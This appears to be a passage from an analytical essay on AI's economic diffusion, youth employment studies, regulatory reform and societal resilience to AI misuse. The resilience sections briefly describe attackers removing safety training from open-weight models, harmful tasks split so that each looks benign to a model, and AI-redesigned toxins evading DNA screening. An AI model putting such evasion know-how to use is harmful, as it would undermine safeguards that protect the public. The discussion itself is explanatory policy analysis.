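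Statistics Canada (2026) ran into the same difficulty. Canadian firms that adopted AI became more productive, but the gains coincided with investment in innovation and other digital technology. A firm that installs AI, replaces its old software and retrains its staff in the same year can't easily tell which change helped. The founders would say that AI raises productivity only as part of a larger reorganization. If so, the question of how much AI alone adds may not have a good answer.

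In national statistics, an effect of AI is most visible in computer programming. Insee (2026), the French statistics institute, noted that over the previous two years employment in the industry had fallen in both France and the United States while the value it produced kept rising. AI doing a growing share of the coding would produce this pattern, but part of the fall in employment could also be a correction after software companies hired heavily during the pandemic.

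Among French firms that used AI or planned to in 2026, 60% expected it to raise their productivity over the next three years, though only 17% expected a significant effect. So far, more firms using generative AI said it had led them to raise prices (4%) than to cut them (1%), perhaps because they were still paying for the investment.

### Why revenue is an imperfect guide

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $90 billion a year in revenue. But that is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so it doesn't establish whether AI has transformed the economy.

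Revenue is also a poor guide to how widely AI has spread, because a few customers can spend enormous amounts. A customer who spent $23,000 a day on agents, like the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, would bring in as much as about 35,000 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. If growth comes mainly from software companies running agents around the clock, revenue could double even if no more hospitals or schools started using AI.

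AI companies' revenue can overstate diffusion because some of their customers are themselves AI startups, which may be spending investors' money on products that nobody has yet found useful. It can also understate diffusion. If a company halves its price and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays flat. People who use free chatbots bring in almost no revenue, however much work they do with them. A breakdown of revenue by industry and customer size would be far more informative than the total.

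### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that AI is already changing whom firms employ comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning the extent to which a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

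They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

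Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Base pay hardly changed.

Two details point towards AI as a cause. The declines were mostly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, according to Anthropic's usage data, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. The age pattern also makes sense, because new graduates rely more on textbook knowledge, which language models also have, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

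### France and Canada

A French study found a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), used administrative records of people starting and ending permanent jobs from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated how exposed each occupation was, taking into account the need for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the results for people aged 21 to 29, which the table sets beside the American ones:

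| Change since November 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France: endings of permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

The French figures look more dramatic because they measure movement in and out of jobs. A company with 100 young employees might once have hired 20 and lost 20 a year. After changes like those in exposed French jobs, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15, so it would shrink by only one person a year. Young people looking for a first job would find far fewer openings, though existing staff might not notice any change.

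It isn't clear which of the two changes came first. Firms may have hired less because AI did some of the work, and nervous employees may then have stayed in their jobs. Or employees may have stopped changing jobs for other reasons, leaving firms with fewer vacancies to fill.

Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. This weakens the case that AI has already replaced many workers in France. It doesn't rule out an effect on young workers, since a firm can hire fewer graduates while keeping the same number of staff.

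In Canada, the evidence for an effect is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The agency looked at youth hiring again in November 2026 and found little evidence that AI caused the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less since chatbots came out, regardless of exposure to AI, and cites official figures showing that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment.

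Young Canadians are having trouble finding work. By mid-2026, unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds was above 20%, and CSLS (2026), an economic research group in Ottawa, calculated that weak hiring explained over 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment. But teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where AI use is low, so something other than AI must be holding back much of their hiring, and it could be affecting graduates too.

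The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* found little sign of a large effect of AI on the Canadian labour market, but some hints that people were having more difficulty finding jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Timing is the main problem for the American result. Iscenko and Millet, two economists at Google, argue that the patterns aren't an early warning about AI. Vacancies in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out in November. Interest rates were rising then, and software and other white-collar firms had reasons unrelated to chatbots to stop expanding. Google sells AI and presumably would prefer to find that it doesn't harm graduates, but the dates still weaken the case for blaming ChatGPT. They also weaken some of the supporting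 evidence, because SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other researchers who found similar effects in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also found that by November 2022 exposed young workers had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall was more than the end of a temporary boom. These findings are strong evidence against the claim that interest rates explain the whole decline, but they leave open how much of the early decline had causes other than AI.

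Remote work is another possible explanation. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reported on research suggesting that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them, and many jobs that people can do at home are also exposed to AI. The Stanford team still found the American gap after accounting for remote work, and also after excluding technology firms and computer occupations.

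The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Employers may have become less keen on graduates, who tend to work in exposed jobs, for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. Payroll data can't separate the two explanations.

The sample of ADP customers also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, that the gap is smaller in national surveys. The difference is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and part of it comes from revisions to the survey data.

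These differences explain much of the disagreement between findings from different countries. The Stanford team looked at a narrow age group in mostly large firms and measured a gap between occupations. The French team counted hires. The Canadian study from January measured employment growth, and employment can grow everywhere while young people in exposed jobs fall behind. Canada's job market is also much weaker for young people generally.

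A weakness of all three approaches is that exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, not what a particular employer does with it. An employer might stop hiring junior translators because AI translates well, or because managers expect that it soon will. AI seems likely to explain some of the American and French gap, particularly the part that has opened since 2024, but how much is still a guess. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

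### Evidence for and against slow diffusion

The labor studies are an ambiguous test of the founders' view. If AI caused most of the 19% gap, many employers changed how they staff their offices within four years, which is quick compared with electrification. If employers are cutting back because of what they expect AI to do, the gap is weak evidence of how far AI has spread. Stable employment doesn't prove that diffusion is slow either, because AI can change a job completely without reducing the number of people who do it. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect more employment growth, although growing firms also have more money to spend on AI.

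Working time and the use of AI in production are better tests. The founders' view would be much stronger if AI still assisted with under a tenth of work tasks in 2028, despite much better models, or if most firms still used it mainly for drafting and summarizing. It would be much weaker if that share reached a third within two or three years, especially in slow-moving fields such as health care and public administration. A clear rise in productivity across many industries would also count against it. If firms took two years to make use of 2024's models but only three months to make use of 2026's, the bottlenecks would be weakening.

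The current evidence is closer to what the founders expected, at least outside software. But most of it covers early 2026 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since.

### The data that researchers lack

Better surveys would help with the measurements Kapoor and colleagues plan. The G7 countries' central banks began to harmonize their surveys in 2026, and a comparison of Germany, Spain, France and Italy is due by the end of the year. But surveys depend on people remembering how they used AI and on managers knowing what their staff do.

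AI companies have much better records. Anthropic already publishes data on the kinds of tasks people bring to Claude, and the Stanford team relied on that data. To measure diffusion, researchers would need similar data from all the large AI companies, in the same categories, broken down by industry, by light and heavy customers, and by chatbots and agents. The companies could publish totals for each group without revealing anyone's conversations.

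Those records still wouldn't show what happened to the work. To measure that, employers would have to share when each team got access to AI, how much the team used it, and how its hiring, output and hours changed afterwards. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can be misleading, because the adopters may have been different to begin with. A large employer could provide more convincing evidence by giving AI to some teams six months before others and choosing the first teams by lottery. A difference that appeared in those six months would be hard to attribute to interest rates or remote work, since all the teams would have faced the same conditions.

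## Can institutions be reformed so that AI's benefits arrive sooner?

Reform could bring some of AI's benefits years sooner. Simple arithmetic shows this for drug development, Kapoor and colleagues' main example.

Suppose that a drug takes four years of laboratory work and then six years of trials in people. AI might make the laboratory work ten times faster, and reform might halve the length of the trials:

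| | Laboratory work | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Faster laboratory work | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Shorter trials | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| Both | 0.4 years | 3 years | 3.4 years |

Halving the trials saves three years, almost as much as the far more impressive speed-up in the laboratory. After that speed-up, the six years of trials make up 94% of the total time, so even an AI that did the laboratory work instantly would save less than another five months.

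Real trials take longer than this. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, estimated that they take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, estimated that a drug entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had about an 8% chance of approval. At that rate, companies have to start trials of 12 or 13 drugs for each one approved. An AI that doubled the success rate would halve that number and save a lot of money, but each successful drug would still spend just as long in trials.

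### What could shorten a trial

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Trials protect patients from useless drugs as well as harmful ones, and anyone who wants to shorten them has to get the same information in less time.

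Better drugs would speed up trials, because a large effect is easier to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a simple trial with two groups needs about 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). If d is 0.25, each group needs 256 patients. If AI finds a drug that works twice as well, each group needs only 64, and doctors can recruit them much sooner. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly blamed much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. But a slow disease still takes years to run its course, and a small trial is more likely to miss a rare side effect.

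Computer simulation has already replaced a few tests. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. A 2022 law ended the general requirement to test drugs on animals before people and allowed computer models as an alternative. Both changes speed up the work done before human trials, but AI is likely to speed up that work anyway.

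Simulating human trials is much harder, because researchers understand few diseases as well as they understand blood sugar. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking a drug called TGN1412 at 1/500 of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. A simulation built on what scientists knew at the time would probably also have predicted that the dose was safe.

Companies and regulators can also save time without skipping any tests. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine went from its first human trial to emergency authorization in the United States in under eight months. The companies overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. This is good evidence that much of the usual delay is waiting between steps. But conditions were unusually favorable because governments had promised to buy the vaccine and infections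 were so common that the main trial produced results quickly. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take years under any rules.

### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, expects rules and trials to hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades, even as scientists' tools became far more powerful. Doctors recently saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing treatment made for that one patient. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make it hard.

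The long fall in drug approvals per dollar is less clear evidence than it looks, because companies may have found the easier drugs first. The decline has also slowed in the past decade, for reasons that partly support both sides. Genetics has made it easier to predict which drugs will work, and AI might do the same. Companies have also moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

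Teslo heard the opposing view at dinner from an employee of an AI company, who said that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". On this view, political obstacles would hardly matter because AI could persuade people to remove them. But a regulator persuaded to skip a trial would know no more about the drug than before. A better objection is that AI will learn to predict a drug's effects in people so well that most trials become unnecessary. That may happen eventually, but the models would need a lot of data about people, and trials produce much of the best data. As Teslo points out, faster trials would therefore help AI improve at medicine.

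Teslo also treats China as a natural experiment in faster trials. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. China's drug industry has changed in many other ways over that time, so it is hard to say how much of this rise came from faster trials. Still, it shows how much a heavily regulated industry can change in ten years.

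### More ideas than laboratories can test

Other scientists have a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

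The scientists who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, but Hall reported that 46% of them spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's work. In biology, checking often means doing the experiment, so better models won't necessarily make it quick.

A longer backlog can be useful, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year should discover more if it picks the best ten from 200 instead of from 20. But the laboratory has to know which ten are best, and Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't measure the quality of the ideas. Nearly half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could remove much of the benefit of having more ideas.

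The researchers recruited people through online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent users of AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports a more optimistic survey, in which 98% of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though all of them were on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The two results are compatible, because discoveries can come faster while untested ideas pile up.

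Research funders could pay for more laboratory capacity. Automated laboratories may eventually help, but they are expensive. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

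Prescription rules protect patients who have misjudged their condition or take another medicine that makes the treatment dangerous. Utah has kept some other protections. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla limits the waiver to 12 months and to the service the company proposed. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under the laws Utah hasn't waived.

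An earlier pilot has been more controversial. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. According to Drug Topics (2026), a physician had to review the first 250 requests before they went to a pharmacy, and Doctronic accepted that it and its physicians were liable for the AI's mistakes. The company then checks 10% of cases, and later random samples. In April, Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the program going.

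Delay does more harm with some medicines than with others. Waiting a month for acne cream makes a patient unhappy, while running out of blood pressure tablets may be dangerous. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies its pilots partly by citing a shortage of mental health providers in most counties. The shortage is serious, but faster acne prescriptions will do very little to relieve it.

Doctronic said its AI agreed with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The other 1% could be harmless differences or dangerous mistakes, and the physicians may sometimes have been wrong. Checking the first few hundred cases can't rule out rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for Doctronic's first 250 requests and 3% for Nolla's first 100 patients. The weekly samples are therefore important,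 even though they look like the least strict stage of the test. Utah would learn the most by comparing these patients with similar ones who see a doctor, and counting missed medicine as well as wrong prescriptions.

### A conference with too many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to react even faster. AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC said its new policies for 2027 were meant to limit the number of papers, maintain their quality, and avoid talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

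Each author can now submit at most five papers, which STOC posts publicly under the authors' names. A human author must explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use. FAccT, another computing conference, made a smaller change in the same direction by replacing its ban on AI-written text with a requirement to disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

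When STOC ended anonymity, it gave up some protection against reviewers favoring famous names. The video may also hurt good researchers who present badly, since STOC lets reviewers reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. But the old rules would have been hard to keep. The previous two conferences each had about 800 submissions, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows STOC received 1,665, even with the limit of five. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, even if only one member reads each paper.

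Nobody knows yet whether the rules work, because authors won't get decisions until February 2027. The organizers describe the rules as experiments but introduced them all at once, so it will be hard to tell which ones helped. They could learn more by asking some reviewers to judge papers without the video and comparing the decisions.

STOC and Utah both suggest that institutions can change quickly. But STOC's committee could vote on its own rules, and Utah had already given an office the power to waive state rules. Reform will usually take much longer where many bodies have to agree.

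### Legal advice from AI

STABL's founders consider bans on AI legal advice an obstacle to progress. In the United States, only licensed lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. This protects clients from bad advice, which is hard to recognize even after a case is over.

The rules also leave many people with no advice at all. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains that more than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the lawsuits have no merit. New York has a form for responding, and most of it is ticking boxes, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", the defense that the other side waited too long. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, then asked a court to confirm that this was legal. It won at first but lost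 on appeal.

An AI tool could explain the form in seconds, but its makers might face the same legal trouble. People can already ask ChatGPT what laches means. The legal uncertainty is therefore most likely to stop small organizations from building tools specifically for people with debts, because they can't afford a long lawsuit.

Utah and Arizona have both loosened their rules on legal businesses. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total, which Curl and colleagues treat as evidence that the change did little harm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because clients who can't recognize bad advice won't complain about it. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorized businesses grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona, but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah after the state's supreme court made it harder to qualify.

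Even good reforms might not stop the arms race between the two sides in a lawsuit. When documents became digital, lawyers could search them much faster, but they also demanded more documents from their opponents. Large companies' average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. AI should do more to lower the price of services such as writing a will, because there is usually no opponent. If AI makes suing easier, courts will also need more judges or simpler procedures to keep cases from waiting longer.

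### Self-driving cars

The evidence for the founders' claim about the safety of self-driving cars is fairly good, at least for one company. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

Waymo studied its own cars in four American cities with mild winters, so the result may not hold for a competitor's cars or in heavy snow. The study also couldn't establish whether the cars prevent deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would cause, on average, less than one death over the distance Waymo studied. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but measuring this directly would take far more driving.

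Permits protect the public from companies whose driverless cars aren't ready. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, while Waymo kept operating. The permit system made it easier for the state to stop Cruise, and the state kept the benefit of the safer company, which it would have lost by banning all driverless cars.

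Delay could lead to many deaths. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and halved the death rate on those miles, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. Some opponents are more worried about drivers' jobs, but helping drivers find other work is a better response to that worry than accepting more deaths.

### When fast reform goes wrong

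A safeguard can look pointless for years before anyone needs it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, under a faster procedure that accepts early evidence. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA withdrew its approval only in 2023, so doctors could prescribe a drug that probably did nothing for 12 years after its approval. New regulators can fail too. Britain set up a board to oversee the private bodies that regulate its lawyers. Curl and colleagues noted that in 2024 the board criticized one of these bodies for not acting properly before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed.

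People who want faster reform reply that keeping a rule is also a choice, and that the people it harms are harder to see. Someone who dies two years before a treatment arrives won't appear in a report on drug safety. Officials also tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for being slow, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. These are good reasons to measure the harm delay causes, but whether a particular rule is too strict also depends on how much harm it prevents.

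Governments can take more risks with a reform if they can spot harm quickly and reverse the change. Acne prescriptions are a good place to start, since patients can stop the treatment and doctors can often see a bad reaction. Shortening a trial is much harder to justify for a drug that healthy people will take for decades, because some harm might appear only after millions have used it. Regulators could approve drugs between these extremes earlier but require a larger trial, and approval would end on a set date unless the company had shown that the drug works. Under such a rule, Makena would have had to leave the market as soon as it missed its deadline, without four more years of argument.

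## How can society withstand harm from widely available AI?

People who want to do serious harm with AI usually also need a weakness to exploit, such as a hospital that runs out-of-date software or a company that makes DNA without checking the order. STABL's founders want governments and companies to fix those weaknesses in advance, because they don't think anyone can keep capable AI away from criminals for long. Some fixes take weeks and others take a decade, so the time available determines which ones can be finished.

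### Why the founders expect capable models to spread

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the main techniques for building AI are public and that a hostile state can match the best models within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments have kept nuclear weapons rare with treaties, inspections and sometimes force, which was easier because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI doesn't have.

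The most dangerous capabilities may take more than a few months to reach criminals. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking, to selected defenders. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The best downloadable model scored about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierML with the largest budget. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a year, criminals may have to wait considerably longer than that. But the head start ends when someone steals a model, finds a cheaper way to train one or catches up.

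Alignment can't prevent all such harm, because a model often lacks information about what its work is for. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone by email into giving away a password. An AI might summarize an employee's public posts and then write a friendly email, and neither task appears harmful without that context. The employer can better stop the attack with email filters and limits on what one stolen password can open. Attackers can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model, as Saxe (2026) points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*.

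### The case for resilience and against non-proliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted proposals for resilience into four kinds:

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of society | A free press, fair labor markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers |
| Defending against particular harms | Early warning systems, AI tools for people who maintain software, protection for whistleblowers |
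| Spreading power more widely | Open models, competition between AI companies, several regulators instead of one |

They expect everything in the first three rows to be helpful however AI develops. They acknowledge that spreading power could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

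Non-proliferation includes licenses for building powerful AI, bans on open-weight models and limits on chip exports. Kapoor and Narayanan think these policies make society brittle. If a country relies on keeping a model secret and the model leaks, it has few other defenses. If thousands of products use the same few approved models, one flaw affects them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Governments would also need stricter and stricter controls as training gets cheaper. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

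Encryption is a slightly convenient example for this argument because it mostly protects people. A model that can help design a virus is harder to defend on those grounds. The argument about brittleness is better, but it is an argument against relying on non-proliferation alone. The founders seem to accept this. In their 2026 essay, they called export controls on chips a modest measure and thought testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

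### Patching software

When a software company finds a security flaw, it has to write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it, which is often the slow part. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

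AI could make such delays much more dangerous. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security leaders said AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes attackers who can use AI to hit tens of thousands of unpatched targets during a lunch break, while an airport still runs a Windows XP machine because other old software depends on it. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks AI favors attackers. Attackers can use AI more freely, and they care little if it crashes a hospital's computers.

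Defenders have some advantages too. Saxe notes that they outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software before releasing it. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found bugs faster than people can. Although anyone can download fuzzers, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that they became mainly defensive tools. The early evidence on AI is also encouraging. Martin reported in September 2026 that software companies had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But three months is a short time, and software users also have a record number of patches to install.

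Even a careful organization will miss some software updates. If a hospital has 500 computers and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, the chance that at least one isn't is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. The hospital therefore also needs to stop an intruder from moving between computers, and to keep backups that an intruder can't reach. It can do both without knowing which bug the next attacker will use.

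OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. The company wants governments to require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. But schools, small hospitals and local agencies often have nobody to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to use AI to search for weaknesses in the systems of these organizations as well as those of technology companies, and governments would probably have to pay for it.

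### Replacing encryption

A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages. NIST, the American standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. Several of them rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem very hard even for a quantum computer.

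HAWK was a lattice-based candidate for another standard, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

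This was close to the best case for a cryptographic failure, because nobody had deployed HAWK yet. It also makes two years of human review weaker evidence of security than it used to be, and many criminal groups could afford $100,000.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four lattice papers by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2^1000 steps (about 10^301), while a typical quasi-polynomial method might take about 10^30.

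The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, says the attack doesn't break NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep switching to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. That week, American officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption people use now, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

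Organizations therefore have to switch sooner from the old methods to new ones that AI has only begun to test. They can reduce the risk by combining two methods, so that an attacker has to break both, and by building systems that make either easy to replace. In March 2025, NIST also chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The switch to quantum-resistant encryption is fast where a few companies control the software. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used it. The switch is much slower in bank systems, medical devices and factory equipment, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has given organizations until 2035 to finish. It is already too late to protect some information, because a spy who recorded someone's encrypted medical files last year can keep them until someone finds a way to read them.

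### Checking DNA orders and detecting outbreaks

An attacker who knows how to make a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make these harder to get. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences.

Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but the checks can miss dangerous ones. In 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA. American rules from that year covered only buyers with federal funding, and the Trump administration ordered a revision in 2025. A screening law would have to cover every supplier to be much use, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

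Screeners also have to keep up with advances in AI. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They worked with the software's makers on a patch for about ten months before publishing their findings in 2025. The improved software caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work, so some still get through. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so their manufacturers would have to build in the same checks.

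If prevention fails, health agencies need to notice an outbreak early. They can look for new viruses in sewage and in samples from travelers, before doctors see enough patients to become suspicious. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller.

But detection is only useful if someone can act on it. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, and an international program now aims for 100. An outbreak that kept doubling every three days would reach everyone on Earth in about 100 days. Governments would need masks, cleaner indoor air and existing drugs to slow it until a vaccine was ready, and they have to pay for all of this during years without an outbreak.

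### Is resilience the most neglected defense?

The founders call resilience the most neglected defense but give no figures. The claim is probably wrong in terms of total spending, at least if ordinary cybersecurity counts as resilience. Gartner, a research firm, forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. AI companies can't be spending nearly that much on alignment, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earn far less than that in a year.

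The claim makes more sense as a comparison of spending with need. Most of the $213 billion protects organizations that can afford protection. CISA, the American agency that helps other organizations defend their networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparing for pandemics required an additional $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up to help fill that gap, had raised about $2 billion in total by the end of 2023.

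That estimate is good evidence of neglect, but a ranking would require a similar estimate for alignment. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would say alignment needs far more money than it gets, and might rank it first.

Kapoor and Narayanan plausibly explain why resilience is neglected. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of these. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and it feels fair to put the burden on the companies that created the risk.

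### Slowing AI development

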